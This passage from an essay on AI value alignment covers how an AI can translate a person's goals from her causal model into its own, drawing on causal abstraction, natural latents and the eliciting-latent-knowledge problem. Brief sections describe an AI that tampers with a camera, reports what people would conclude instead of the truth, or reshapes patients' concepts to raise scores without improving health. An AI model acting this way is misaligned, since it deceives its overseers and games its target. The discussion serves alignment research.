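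In the human study, 12 participants each played 45 games with the system's help and 45 without, in an order that varied between players. Each of the nine possible landing sites was a separate task. The learned physics ran more slowly than the real game, which matched the way people crashed, as if they underestimated gravity. With help, they landed successfully much more often and crashed much less (p < 0.0001 for both). They also switched actions more often, 84 times a minute instead of 18.

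The players' ratings are even more relevant to anchoring. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. They felt more in control even though the system was often replacing the button they had pressed with another one. Their agreement with a similar statement that left out the word "intended" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not statistically significant. At least in this game, doing what people meant was different from doing what they literally commanded, and they preferred the former.

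It is an early result, and several features limit what it shows about anchoring. The players and the system used the same buttons and variables, such as position and speed, so nobody had to translate between ontologies. The fitted physics had seven adjustable settings, but game speed mattered far more than the other six. The system helped each player with a model fitted to earlier players' games, and a model fitted afterwards to that player's own games came out the same. This could mean that people see the game in the same way, but a model that varies mostly in speed can capture few individual differences.

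The study also compared help only with no help. The assisted lander moved 30% more slowly on average, so a cruder system that simply slowed it down might have produced part of the benefit. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people may know the real physics but lack the time or mental capacity to plan with it. The players would then have no false belief to recover, only a simplified model that they used under pressure. Researchers can't tell from the button presses alone whether players held a false belief or used a simplified model.

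Later work has addressed parts of the problem separately. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) applies the same idea to people's feedback on an AI's work. Chen and colleagues' 2026 model suggests a further difficulty, since fitting one fixed set of beliefs to all of a person's behaviour will work poorly if she changes her representation while planning.

### Which errors to correct

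The lander system uses the player's mistaken beliefs about the physics to infer from her actions where she is trying to go, then uses the real physics to get her there. This separates her beliefs about effects from what she wants. The same approach applies to the office worker with the disconnected thermostat. He turns the dial because he believes it works, so an AI should infer that he is cold and warm the office some other way.

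If an AI assumes the man knows the dial doesn't work, it may conclude that he enjoys turning it. If it instead acts on his mistaken belief that the dial works, it will turn the dial for him and he will stay cold.

The separation is easy in the game because we can describe a landing between the flags without mentioning the player's theory of thrusters. It is harder for warmth, which a person partly identifies by its effects. Suppose a person wants a warm room, and an AI finds a way to make her skin feel warm in freezing air. The AI could dismiss a mistaken theory of how the heater works, but it can't dismiss her belief that a warm room keeps the pipes from bursting, because that belief is true of ordinary warm rooms and is part of why she wanted one.

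An omission needs different treatment because there is no false belief to correct. If her plan leaves out humidity, the AI should ask her about it before changing the humidity. Chen and colleagues' model suggests that she could add humidity to her representation as soon as it became relevant. The wording and order of the AI's questions could influence her answer, so it would do better to describe the dry air and its effect on her throat than to ask whether humidity is one of her variables.

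The lander's rule also picks an action, instead of stopping, when none comes close to what the player expects. De Blanc's search has the same weakness. For example, a player who ignores inertia may expect the craft to halt at once. No thruster can achieve that, but the formula still selects whichever action comes closest. In a game, the player loses only a spacecraft that she can replace, but an AI that runs someone's house should tell them when nothing it can do comes close to what they expect.

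## Theorems on carrying a value from one causal model to another

An AI that knows a person's causal model still has to connect that person's variables with its own. De Blanc's map can do this only when both models have the same set of actions. Work on causal abstraction, which relates a detailed causal model to a coarser one, removes this restriction by adding a map between the two models' interventions.

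### Two routes to the same answer

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when two causal models with different levels of detail can both describe the same system. Their first map, τ, turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one. Their second map, ω, turns each allowed intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the coarse one. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

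τ(P_detailed after do(i)) = P_coarse after do(ω(i))

Each P is a probability distribution over the states of a model. Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result (left) must give the same distribution as translating the intervention and then applying it in the coarse model (right).

In utility translation, the AI's model is the detailed one and the person's is the coarse one. If her utility function is U, the AI can evaluate its own states with U∘τ, much as de Blanc's agent does. When the condition holds, the AI and the person also agree on how each allowed intervention would affect the things she values.

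Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the example of an election with 99 voters. A campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements, and the voters form three groups of 33 whose members respond to the advertisements in the same way. The detailed model has a variable for each vote, while the coarse model has only the three group totals and the winner. Predicting an advertisement's effect on each voter and adding up the votes gives the same totals as predicting them directly with the coarse model. But if someone could change only voter 3's vote, it would be unclear which intervention on the coarse model would correspond to that change.

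Rubenstein and colleagues also require ω to preserve order. If someone can perform one intervention on top of another without undoing it, the same must be true of their translations. Otherwise the coarse model might treat the second intervention as undoing the first.

One example of a failed translation comes from medicine. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their experiments gave conflicting results. The current view is that one component, LDL, promotes heart disease and another, HDL, protects against it, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) illustrate this with invented numbers in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* Each unit of LDL adds 2 to a heart disease score and each unit of HDL subtracts 1. If the two vary independently and by similar amounts, a unit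 of total cholesterol appears to add one half in ordinary data. But a diet that raises total cholesterol by one unit adds 2 if the increase is all LDL and subtracts 1 if it is all HDL.

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averaging several causes is safe in a simple linear model if each has the same total effect on the outcomes. The two kinds of cholesterol don't meet this condition. Air and wall temperature would meet it if a one-degree change in either had the same effect on a person's comfort.

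### The list of allowed interventions

The condition applies only to interventions on a list that the modeller chooses. Rubenstein and colleagues describe a room with two light bulbs and a window, in which nobody can reach the light switch or cover the window, so the list contains only removing one bulb or both. Beckers and Halpern say that the list might consist of the interventions under our control. A causal viewpoint enters the mathematics through this list, since Price's direct options are what an agent takes to be under its immediate control.

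The condition is too easy to meet when the list of allowed interventions is short. Beckers and Halpern show that if the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other, given suitable probabilities. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) makes the more general point that with few allowed interventions, the condition constrains few distributions and ties the two models together only weakly.

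Beckers and Halpern therefore propose stricter definitions. The first requires the condition to hold for every assignment of probabilities to the background circumstances, so that a convenient choice cannot hide a difference. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) replies that this problem does not arise in its framework, which checks the effects of interventions independently of the probabilities.

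Another change removes the freedom to choose ω, the map between interventions. In what Beckers and Halpern call a τ-abstraction, the map between states determines ω. An intervention on detailed variables counts as setting certain coarse variables to certain values if translating every detailed state compatible with it gives exactly the coarse states in which those variables have those values. Every coarse state must also have at least one detailed counterpart. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) adopts this definition because exact transformations are arguably too flexible.

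A long list of interventions can make the condition impossible to meet. Beckers and Halpern describe a falling object with a velocity, a height and a mass, and a coarse model that contains only its kinetic and potential energy. Suppose someone doubles only the mass. Any pair of energies is still compatible with the new mass, given the right velocity and height, so the rule counts this as doing nothing to the coarse model, even though both energies double. If we remove interventions on the mass alone from the list and keep those that set all three variables together, the coarse model works again.

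The example also shows that two coarse variables can depend on one detailed variable, since both energies depend on the mass. Beckers and Halpern call an abstraction constructive if each coarse variable depends on its own separate group of detailed variables. They expect constructive abstractions to be the most common in practice. They also conjecture that, under minor technical conditions, any abstraction that works for every intervention on the coarse model is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of abstractions that work for every such intervention but are not constructive. People's concepts may also overlap. For example, someone's ideas of warmth and stuffiness might both depend on humidity. If an AI can't sort its own variables into a separate group for each idea, it should not assume from this that it has misunderstood her.

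### When the air and the walls come apart

The heated room shows what happens with a short list and with a long one. The numbers that follow are only an illustration. Suppose the AI's model has variables for air temperature (A), wall temperature (R, which earlier stood for the thermometer reading) and the reading (M):

A = aH + e

R = aH + e

M = A

In the person's model, the room's warmth W depends on the heater setting H, with W = aH + e, and the thermometer reading M equals W. She wants W to be at least 20 degrees. She can change H by turning the heater or M by gripping the thermometer. Every heater setting makes the air and the walls equally warm, and the thermometer measures the air. The AI can also set the air temperature A and the wall temperature R separately.

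The AI could translate warmth as the thermometer reading, the air temperature, the wall temperature, or the mean of the air and wall temperatures. On ordinary days all four are equal. Suppose the human grips the thermometer in a room at 18 degrees, and the reading rises to 30. In her model the warmth is still 18, but it becomes 30 if the AI translates warmth as the reading.

| Warmth translated as | She turns the heater | She grips the thermometer | Value if the AI sets A = 22 and R = 14 | At least 20? |
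|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | agrees with her model | disagrees | 22 | yes |
| A | agrees | agrees | 22 | yes |
| R | agrees | agrees | 14 | no |
| (A + R)/2 | agrees | agrees | 18 | no |

Even the failure of the first translation depends on how the AI classifies her action. Under the original definition, which leaves ω free, the AI could count gripping the thermometer as setting the warmth to 30. The two routes would then agree, as long as warmth affected nothing else in either model. The stricter definition rules this out, because if warmth and the reading were the same thing, no state of the AI's model would correspond to a cold room with a high reading.

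The other three translations pass every test she can run, and so do the infinitely many other formulas that give t when the air and the walls are both at t. For example, A + 100(A − R) agrees with her about every room she can produce, but it gives a value of 20.1 to a room with air at 10.1 degrees and walls at 10. An AI that adopted this formula could satisfy her translated wish with very little effort and leave her cold. A list limited to her own interventions therefore does not protect her once the AI can make interventions that she can't.

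Now suppose we add the AI's interventions to the list. Translating warmth as the air temperature still works, because setting the walls to 14 changes neither the air nor the reading. The other two translations fail. In her model the reading always equals the warmth unless someone interferes with the thermometer, but when A = 22 and R = 14 the reading is 22, while these translations put the warmth at 14 and 18. The longer list singles out the air temperature only because the thermometer measures air. If it had measured the wall instead, the same reasoning would have led to the wall temperature.

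A better test might be the effect of warmth on her comfort, since she cares about comfort and uses the reading only as evidence. Suppose her comfort depends on the mean of the two temperatures. With the air at 22 and the walls at 14, she feels as she would in an ordinary room at 18, which supports translating warmth as the mean. But then the thermometer, which reads 22, no longer measures warmth. In her model, a single number determines both the reading and her comfort. That number would have to be 22 to match the reading and 18 to match her comfort, so no translation can preserve both effects.

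Under the original definition, the AI could also try describing what it did as setting the warmth to 18 and tampering with the thermometer so that it reads 22. This fits the facts until she grips the thermometer and the reading rises to 30. Her grip adds an intervention in the AI's model but undoes the supposed tampering in the translation. The requirement to preserve order forbids this, and the stricter definition doesn't allow the description at all.

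Comfort can settle which rooms count as warm if it is her main reason for wanting warmth. But if she also wants to keep the pipes in the walls from freezing, the wall temperature matters more for that purpose. She never had to decide which effect of warmth she cared about most, because her heater always produced them together. The AI would have to ask her, or replace her single wish with separate wishes for her comfort and her pipes. Warmth should remain the goal, with comfort used only to help decide which rooms count as warm.

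In a real house, her experience would narrow the choice of formula a little. When she opens a window briefly in winter, the air cools before the walls do, so she knows something about rooms where the two temperatures differ. That might be enough to rule out the formula that multiplies the difference by 100, but she would learn much less from it about a room with walls eight degrees colder than the air.

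### Natural latents

If some structure were the same for every agent, a translation could preserve it, and nobody would need to choose a list of interventions. Wentworth and Lorell propose conditions for a latent variable of this kind, which they call a natural latent.

Two hypothetical agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that anyone who knows its value learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. The second, redundancy, is that one can work out its value from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. An example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. One can estimate it from any moderately large portion of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one portion reveal almost nothing about a distant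 one.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is natural, it is a function of any latent variable Bob uses that also satisfies mediation. Bob's variable accounts for everything that connects X₁ and X₂, so it must contain anything they have in common. This includes Alice's variable, because either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine it.

They also prove the converse, that among variables that satisfy mediation, only natural ones have this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, because each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each of X₁ and X₂ determines her variable on its own.

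The result tolerates small errors. Let ε_med measure how far Bob's variable is from satisfying mediation, and let ε_red be the uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains after seeing only X₁ or only X₂. Then the uncertainty about her variable that remains once Bob's is known is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell calculate this bound for two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. Alice's variable is whether the first batch has more heads or more tails, and Bob's is the bias. The second batch predicts the majority in the first almost perfectly, leaving about 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. Bob's variable satisfies mediation exactly, so the bound is about 0.12 bits.

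In the heated room, let X₁ be the air temperature and X₂ the wall temperature. As long as only the heater changes them, they are always equal, and their common value is a natural latent. The person's warmth is therefore a function of any latent variable the AI uses that satisfies mediation. This result is stated without reference to heaters, hands or her causal viewpoint, which makes it attractive as an observer-independent target.

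The guarantee no longer holds once the AI sets the air to 22 and the walls to 14. Wentworth and Lorell point out that an exact natural latent exists only if some equation links the two parts with probability 1. Here the equation is A = R, and the AI's settings violate it. The theorem is still true, but it applies to a distribution that no longer describes the room. If the AI's latent variables are A and R themselves, the theorem implies that warmth is a function of them but determines that function only where A = R. This leaves the same infinite set of formulas that passed the tests with the heater.

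The two agents could agree on a new distribution that includes the AI's actions, but this may not help. If the AI varies the air and wall temperatures independently, no fact about the room can be worked out both from the air alone and from the walls alone, so the only exact natural latent is a constant. If the AI always keeps the air eight degrees warmer than the walls, each temperature determines the other, so a non-constant natural latent exists again. But the conditions fix a natural latent only up to relabelling. The same room could be labelled 22, 14 or 18, so the conditions don't determine whether it meets a wish for at least 20.

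Allowing some error does not solve the problem either, because the bound is an average that weights each case by how often it occurs. Suppose that for any wall temperature, the air matches it on 999 days in 1,000 and otherwise takes one of 20 other values with equal probability. Knowing the wall temperature then leaves about 0.016 bits of uncertainty about the air temperature, so the theorem guarantees a translation of the air temperature with at most about 0.03 bits of uncertainty. If the AI then makes every day like the rare ones, we cannot use that bound to judge how well the translation will work.

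Natural latents also can't distinguish warmth from the thermometer reading on ordinary days, since the two are always equal. To separate them, the agreed distribution must include days when she grips the thermometer. On those days the air and the walls still match each other, but the reading differs from both. Here her own interventions give the agents information they need to find the right variable.

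The agents must also agree on how to divide what they observe into parts. This is easier for two people in a room than for a person with one thermometer and an AI with thousands of sensors. Some things people care about also aren't redundant, meaning that there aren't two separate observations that each reveal them. For example, there may be nothing observable today that reveals whether a vanished friend is happy.

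Wentworth and Lorell's theorems are about predictions. They can help explain why people and AI systems arrive at many of the same concepts, and an AI can use them to look for candidates for what a person means by "warm". But the AI needs other information to choose between candidates that differ only under new interventions.

### Which actions count as which interventions

In the heated room example, the AI could make the wrong translation seem correct by redescribing what someone had done. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that this difficulty affects all causal models, because interventions are defined in a mathematical model, while actions happen in the world. A model predicts nothing about an action until someone decides which intervention it counts as.

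A dialogue between Omar and Sofia illustrates this. Omar has data on two quantities, A and B. Sofia believes that A causes B and predicts that if he sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution. Omar makes B equal 5 and finds that A is now always 1. Sofia says that he must have intervened on A as well and asks him to try again. When he finally gets the result she predicted, she accepts that he has intervened only on B and concludes that she was right.

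No result could have proved Sofia wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if an action counts as an intervention exactly when it has the effects the model predicts for that intervention, every model that fits the ordinary data passes every test. They also show how easily this happens. Consider four rules:

- If an action has exactly the effects of some intervention in the model, it counts as that intervention.
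- An action can't count as two interventions with different effects.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeller includes.
- An action that creates new dependencies between the variables, beyond those the model allows, doesn't count as an intervention.

Anyone who follows all four rules ends up reasoning like Sofia, at least about actions that change something, even though each rule sounds reasonable. Testing a causal model therefore requires giving up one of the rules. For example, one can insist that every action changes a single variable, and reject the model if the results don't fit.

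Jørgensen and colleagues also consider counting only the simplest way of bringing something about. If we want to know how smoking affects the heart, a volunteer who takes up smoking and starts a strict exercise programme is not a good test, because he has done more than he needed to. But people can disagree about what is simple. In one example, a figure stands on one of six squares, three to the left and three to the right. Two of the left squares give a reward of +1, and the middle one gives −1. A model that distinguishes only "left" and "right" predicts that going left gives +1 two times in three. If the simplest way to go left is to pick any left square at random, the model is correct. If the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, the figure always stops at the middle square and the model is wrong.

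A person and an AI could disagree about the heated room in the same way. For her, the simplest way to warm the room is to turn up the heater, which warms the air and the walls together. For an AI with separate controls for the air and the walls, warming only the air may be simpler. Her causal model correctly predicts the results of "warming the room" under her standard of simplicity but not under the AI's. Anchoring would use her standard, so the AI would know what she means when she asks it to warm the room, but not how she would value a room with air at 22 and walls at 14.

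Jørgensen and colleagues also note that, under some of their rules, a model can be valid for a small set of actions and stop being valid when the set grows. The person's model of warmth is valid for the heater but fails when the AI starts to control the walls. Under such a rule, she could have been right about her room until the AI arrived.

Their criticism extends to causal abstraction. The map ω takes an intervention on the detailed model to the corresponding intervention on the coarse one, but it doesn't determine which real actions count as interventions on the detailed model. Adding an even more detailed model raises the same question about that model. Artificial neural networks are an exception, because a network is built as a causal model and changing the activation of a neuron is an unambiguous intervention on it. This exception doesn't cover things outside the network, such as the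 temperature of a room the AI heats.

Scientists usually avoid these disputes because they share conventions about what a proper experiment looks like. Jørgensen and colleagues see less reason to expect a human scientist and a language model to share those conventions, so they conclude that the two should explicitly state the link between actions and interventions. Anchoring supplies part of that link for actions the person can perform. For example, turning the knob sets the heater, and gripping the thermometer sets the reading.

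Besides having an explicit link, a translation must preserve the differences that the person cares about. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that a representation that gives every state of the world the same value qualifies as causal under their definition, because its one prediction never fails. An AI that translated warmth into such a variable would make no causal mistakes, but it would have no reason to heat the room.

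### Knowledge from another's perspective

In *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025) start from the view that every causal model is some subject's imperfect representation. A subject can be a person, an AI agent, a pollution sensor or a bank's trading book. They consider it ill-posed to ask for the one true causal description of a system. They distinguish this from relativism because they question only whether a system has a single description, not whether descriptions have meaning.

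In this framework, two subjects can communicate if their causal knowledge has a common abstraction that is consistent with both on the effects of interventions. The first subject's knowledge is mapped up to this shared abstraction and then down to the second subject, who receives it from its own perspective, while only the first subject has full access to the original knowledge.

The mathematics shows how such transfers could work, but D'Acunto and Battiloro assume, rather than prove, that causal knowledge is relative. A critic could use the same mathematics and regard each model as a partial view of one objective causal structure.

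Either way, what reaches the AI depends on what the shared abstraction contains. As long as only the heater changes the room's temperature, the person's whole model can serve as the shared abstraction. Once the AI controls the air and the walls separately, a shared abstraction that is also correct about these new interventions must drop either her variable for warmth or one of that variable's effects.

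D'Acunto and Battiloro also allow subjects to communicate through intermediaries, each of which filters the knowledge through its own perspective. Suppose a tenant with asthma tells her landlord how she wants her flat heated, and the landlord instructs the AI. If the landlord doesn't distinguish dry heat from ordinary heat, the AI will never learn that she does, even if its own model has a variable for humidity.

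## Arguments about an AI that outgrows the human model

Anchoring ties an AI's goals to a person's model of the world, which the AI will outgrow. As the AI learns more and gains new powers, it will meet more situations that the person's model describes badly or not at all. This objection has three forms that need different answers.

One version of the argument is that the human model contains variables for things that do not exist. Ghosts are the usual example, and *The Pointers Problem* adds the perpetual motion machine, which people can think about even though it is probably impossible. An AI could identify a person's causal viewpoint perfectly and still find nothing in the world that matches these variables.

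In another form, the human model has one variable where the AI's has several. Depression is an example, and so is the warmth of a room whose air and walls have different temperatures. This case is often easier, because the thing the person cares about does exist. Someone who learns that her chair consists of atoms can go on wanting the chair, and an AI that models atoms needs only a rule for which arrangements count as a chair. That rule is harder to write for arrangements that nobody has had to classify.

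The objection can also concern actions that only the AI can take. *The Pointers Problem* notes that genetic engineering might not have fitted into the world model of premodern thinkers. A medieval farmer could not give an AI a useful opinion on editing genes, but may have a good concept of a healthy child. If healthier children are the only result, the AI can work out for itself how editing genes leads to them and apply the farmer's values to that result.

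If the action leads to something new, the farmer's values may not apply to it. Wei Dai, who has written about how people's values survive changes in their world models, describes a future in which one person has a vast number of copies or minds merge into groups without clear boundaries. The farmer's variable for "a person" would then have the same defect as the variable for depression.

### An anchor that moves

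An AI that helps people also changes the human viewpoint it was supposed to be based on. Once the farmer can ask the AI for things, asking becomes one of his direct options in Price's sense, and whatever the AI would do at his request becomes an indirect one. Gene editing then belongs to his causal viewpoint, even though he doesn't understand how it works. This seems to answer the complaint about actions that only the AI can take, but the causal structure seen from his new position now consists largely of what the AI can do, and he understands little of that.

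A designer can keep the AI's powers out of the anchor by treating the AI as part of the farmer's surroundings, but this doesn't keep out what the farmer learns from the AI. Wang (2026) argued in a conference talk that some machine learning models construct social concepts when they make predictions. Because developers face unavoidable trade-offs, these concepts differ from ours, and they can replace ours and change how we think of ourselves.

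Suppose an AI that runs a clinic gives each patient a "resilience" score, and after some years the patients value high scores as an end in themselves. If the AI's target follows the patients' current concepts, the AI has partly created its own target, and it may be able to raise the scores without making anyone healthier. Wang argues that this can happen but does not say how often it does.

A designer could fix the anchor at a date, such as the day before the AI arrived, so that the AI could gain nothing by changing how people think. But a fixed date excludes good changes as well as bad ones. If the farmer studied medicine for ten years without the AI's help, the anchor would still exclude his new concepts. Only a revisable anchor could include the good changes, and it needs a rule for recognising them.

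### What is so and what a person would conclude

An AI can put its knowledge into a person's terms in two very different ways. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the difference with an imaginary building that protects a diamond. One part of the building's AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part searches for actions whose predicted footage people like. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. If the predictor forecasts the footage correctly, its calculations must somehow reflect the trick. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a third part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

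They assume for simplicity that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks, sets of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which. The people's network might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. One possible reporter, the direct translator, looks through those points for the diamond and reports the matching value of the people's variable. Another, the human simulator, reports what people would conclude from the actions and the footage alone.

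Training may not favour the direct translator. People have to supply the answers used in training, and the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers wherever people can tell what happened. Where people make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and gets a better score.

One remedy is to reward simplicity, since the human simulator must contain a model of human reasoning and the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's network grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so for a large enough predictor the human simulator could be simpler. A penalty on computing time may also fail, although Christiano and colleagues find it more hopeful. They reject a training method if they can describe one plausible case where it fails, so their examples show that these methods aren't guaranteed to work,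 not that they would usually fail.

Anchoring is closer to direct translation because it lets the AI use its own evidence and numbers. An AI that judged its plans by what people would conclude from the results would have a reason to deceive them.

Demski's formula in *Policy Alignment* is harder to classify, because it uses the person's own probabilities. Unlike simple human simulation, it takes account of everything the robot has observed, not just what a person would see. But Christiano and colleagues also consider a reporter that can fail even though it draws the best possible inferences within the human network. A thief might corrupt a computer's memory by exploiting an effect in transistors that occurs under conditions that look harmless to people. If the human network cannot represent this effect, better reasoning within the network will not reveal the theft. Demski's formula has the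 same weakness unless the person's beliefs allow for physics she has never heard of.

Direct translation has a different drawback, which is that the person's variable must correspond to something. Christiano and colleagues mostly restrict themselves to questions with a clear answer, but they discuss some borderline cases. In one, people think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while the AI's model contains viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only thing in the people's model that explains such clusters. Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to answer that miasma was present. If somebody had instead poisoned everyone on the guest list, people might draw the same conclusion, but the AI should not agree. "Miasma" would therefore refer to whatever normally produces these outbreaks.

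This rule suits anchoring, because it identifies a variable by its place in the person's causal model. But it works badly for ghosts. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy and believes they make her stairs creak at night, when the real cause is cooling wood. Under the rule, "ghost" would refer to the wood, which explains the creaking but can't be happy, so the rule would lose the reason she cared about ghosts.

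Christiano and colleagues have a more promising idea for handling actions that people don't understand, which is to check whether people's simple causal story about why things look normal still holds. A chair looks the same as it did a minute ago because it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it. If someone has swapped it for a carefully chosen copy, that story is false, even if the swap relied on unfamiliar physics. The AI only has to report that the story no longer holds, without explaining the swap, and people can then reject the plan. The same test distinguishes happy people from actors pretending to be happy.

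A person's causal viewpoint can therefore protect her against actions that lie outside it. But it also makes every unfamiliar cause suspect, so a gene therapy that really cured a child would raise the same alarm as an impostor. The test also misses interference that looks like chance. If Bob picks the number 7 at random and a tiny machine in his brain influenced the choice, Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation. The test would catch the machine if Bob answered that Paris is the capital of France only because the machine produced the word, since it would then be false to say that he answered from what he learned at school.

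### Keeping the original concepts

One answer to the objection is to let the AI predict the world with any model but judge outcomes only in terms of the person's original ontology. Dai thinks people already do something like this. He imagines a robot that collects loose change around a house and models the world as everyday objects. A prankster replaces its model with particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function assigns no values to arrangements of particles.

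Learning physics doesn't stop people from functioning. According to Dai, we keep our everyday ontology, which divides the world into oneself, other people and lifeless matter, and add rules of thumb for consulting physics in particular situations. For example, a doctor can use a scanner to find out why someone is in pain without deciding which movements of particles constitute pain.

Dai considers this clever but doubts that it would still work in a world of copied and merged minds. He is also not much reassured by the example of people who lose their faith in God, because they remove one kind of being from their model but keep themselves, other people and matter. That change is small compared with a move to particle physics. Dai takes seriously the possibility that no acceptable translation exists. Evolution assembled our models piecemeal, and many people would reject a translation that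 relied on arbitrary choices.

One reply is that there are too many possible translations rather than too few, since many rules would agree with us about every case we have met. Infinitely many formulas for warmth, for example, agree about ordinary rooms. But this reply doesn't remove Dai's worry, because choosing one of the formulas may be the kind of arbitrary step people would reject.

Another reply is that our values already apply to the physical world. The world shapes a person's model through her senses, and she uses the model to judge how good things are. Combining these two processes gives a judgement for every state of the world that she could observe, even if she believes in ghosts. However, this is human simulation, so a world in which someone has fooled her gets the same score as the world she thinks she lives in.

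Vanessa Kosoy has outlined a frozen ontology that leaves room for learning. It starts from a deliberately vague model with a fixed set of states and a reward for each. For every state and action, the model allows a range of probabilities for what happens next. Each detailed hypothesis about the world must include a map f from its own states to those of the vague model, and its predictions, once mapped, must fall within the allowed range. If r is the original reward, the reward on the detailed states is r∘f. De Blanc's translated utility function has the same form, but his agent searches for one best map, while Kosoy makes a map part of every hypothesis.

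Suppose a gardener thinks of trees as either healthy or sick and assumes that a watered tree has at least a 0.8 probability of being healthy. A more detailed hypothesis separates the leaves from the roots. After watering, it gives a probability of 0.7 that both are sound, 0.2 that only the leaves are sound, and 0.1 that neither is. If the map counts a tree as healthy when its leaves are sound, the probability of health is 0.9, which is consistent with the gardener's model. If the map also requires sound roots, the probability is only 0.7, which is inconsistent with it. Her confidence in watering therefore makes "healthy" mean that the leaves are sound, and an AI that adopted this meaning might let the roots rot.

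A vaguer model would avoid this. If the gardener assumed a probability of only 0.6, both maps would be acceptable. But no observation could then show which is right, because they give the same predictions about leaves and roots. Kosoy leaves open what an agent can be sure of learning when observations can't distinguish its hypotheses. Ghosts also remain a problem. If the vague model has a state for happy ghosts and one for unhappy ghosts but none for their absence, then under every hypothesis the ghosts must be one or the other.

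Kosoy wants the AI to start from the person's prior beliefs as well as her values. The AI would still have an advantage over her because it would act and observe in different ways. For example, it might have a computer it can program, which would in effect let it consider more hypotheses than she could.

### Stopping where the concepts fail

In the discussion of his post, Wentworth said that a general method for finding correspondences between models could probably succeed for most concepts. *The Pointers Problem* argues that even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives it information about other trees, so the concept of a tree is more than a human quirk. Where translation isn't possible, as with ghosts, Wentworth wants the method to report an error instead of returning a wrong answer.

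Reporting an error is safer than acting on a bad translation, but it leaves the person's wish unfulfilled. Wentworth concedes that there is no obviously correct way to handle these errors. An AI that outgrows the human model may also have to stop more and more often, including in new situations where its help would be most valuable. A concept may also fail only in some cases, so the AI would need to judge each case as well as the concept in general. For example, "depression" may correspond well enough to something in most patients but to nothing definite in a patient with an unusual combination of symptoms.

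### Letting people decide how to revise

In a comment on *The Pointers Problem*, Demski argued that nobody should impose a correspondence from outside, because people have preferences about what to do when their own concepts fail. He also repeated his view that an AI should use a person's beliefs as well as her values.

Readers had objected to this idea because people's actual beliefs are often irrational. Demski answers that the AI should use the beliefs people would endorse on reflection. People constantly revise their ontologies, and an AI should learn how they think those revisions should be made.

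Relying on the person's own reflection handles wishes about ghosts better than a formula could. Someone who stops believing in ghosts might decide that she really wanted people to remember the dead, or she might drop the wish altogether. Either choice makes sense, and it is hers to make. But the AI has to predict her choice before she has reflected. That choice may depend on which arguments she hears first, and the AI may be the one presenting them.

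Christiano and colleagues face the same difficulty in a sketch of how an AI could choose actions if it answered questions honestly. Today's person judges only the near future, such as whether she will be safe and fed tomorrow, and picks a future version of herself whom she trusts to decide next. That version picks another, and so on, until someone in the sequence understands enough to judge the distant future. The values used to judge the future therefore start with today's person and change in steps that each decision-maker approves. Small errors could accumulate, but Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already run it in ordinary life when their choices affect who they become.

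Manipulation is harder to accept, because no single step has to look wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer that leads someone, five years later, to spend his time making paperclips. He can't detect the manipulation, but beforehand he didn't care which of many advertisements he saw, and almost all of his possible future selves who saw a different one would consider this a bad result. The AI could therefore rely on what his possible future selves conclude on average.

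This method can also go wrong if most possible mixtures of air would slowly make people lose their reason, because the average future self would then have lost it. The AI would need a further rule that favours the conditions to which people are adapted. Christiano and colleagues also propose that the people who judge a possible future should not be the people who live in it, so that the AI can't get a better score by making them easy to satisfy. This is an argument for tying the anchor to a particular date, at least for each decision. They regard the approach as plausible but far from worked out.

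The 2026 paper *Constituting What Counts* divides the work between people and AI, drawing on phenomenology, a branch of philosophy that studies how the world appears to someone in a particular situation. According to the paper, a person and an AI each build a picture of the world from their own position, and designers should create a meeting point for the two pictures. People would decide which enduring things exist, such as trees and patients, and the AI would infer the processes that involve them, such as growth and illness. The paper bases this division on accountability and on the particular situations of people and machines, not on a claim that machines can't pick out things for themselves.

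The division works well when the AI does something new to a familiar thing, because the AI can describe the new process in any way. It is harder to apply to concepts that lump several phenomena together. A person may think of depression as a single enduring condition, while the AI models it as a process in which several phenomena reinforce one another. They would then disagree about whether depression is a thing or a process, and so about who should define it.

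### Concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked

The objection matters most if AI systems develop concepts that people lack. Christiano and colleagues think a clean break, such as an AI with a new fundamental physics, is unlikely. They worry more about messy differences that aren't just a matter of more or less detail. Chess is one place to look for such differences. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

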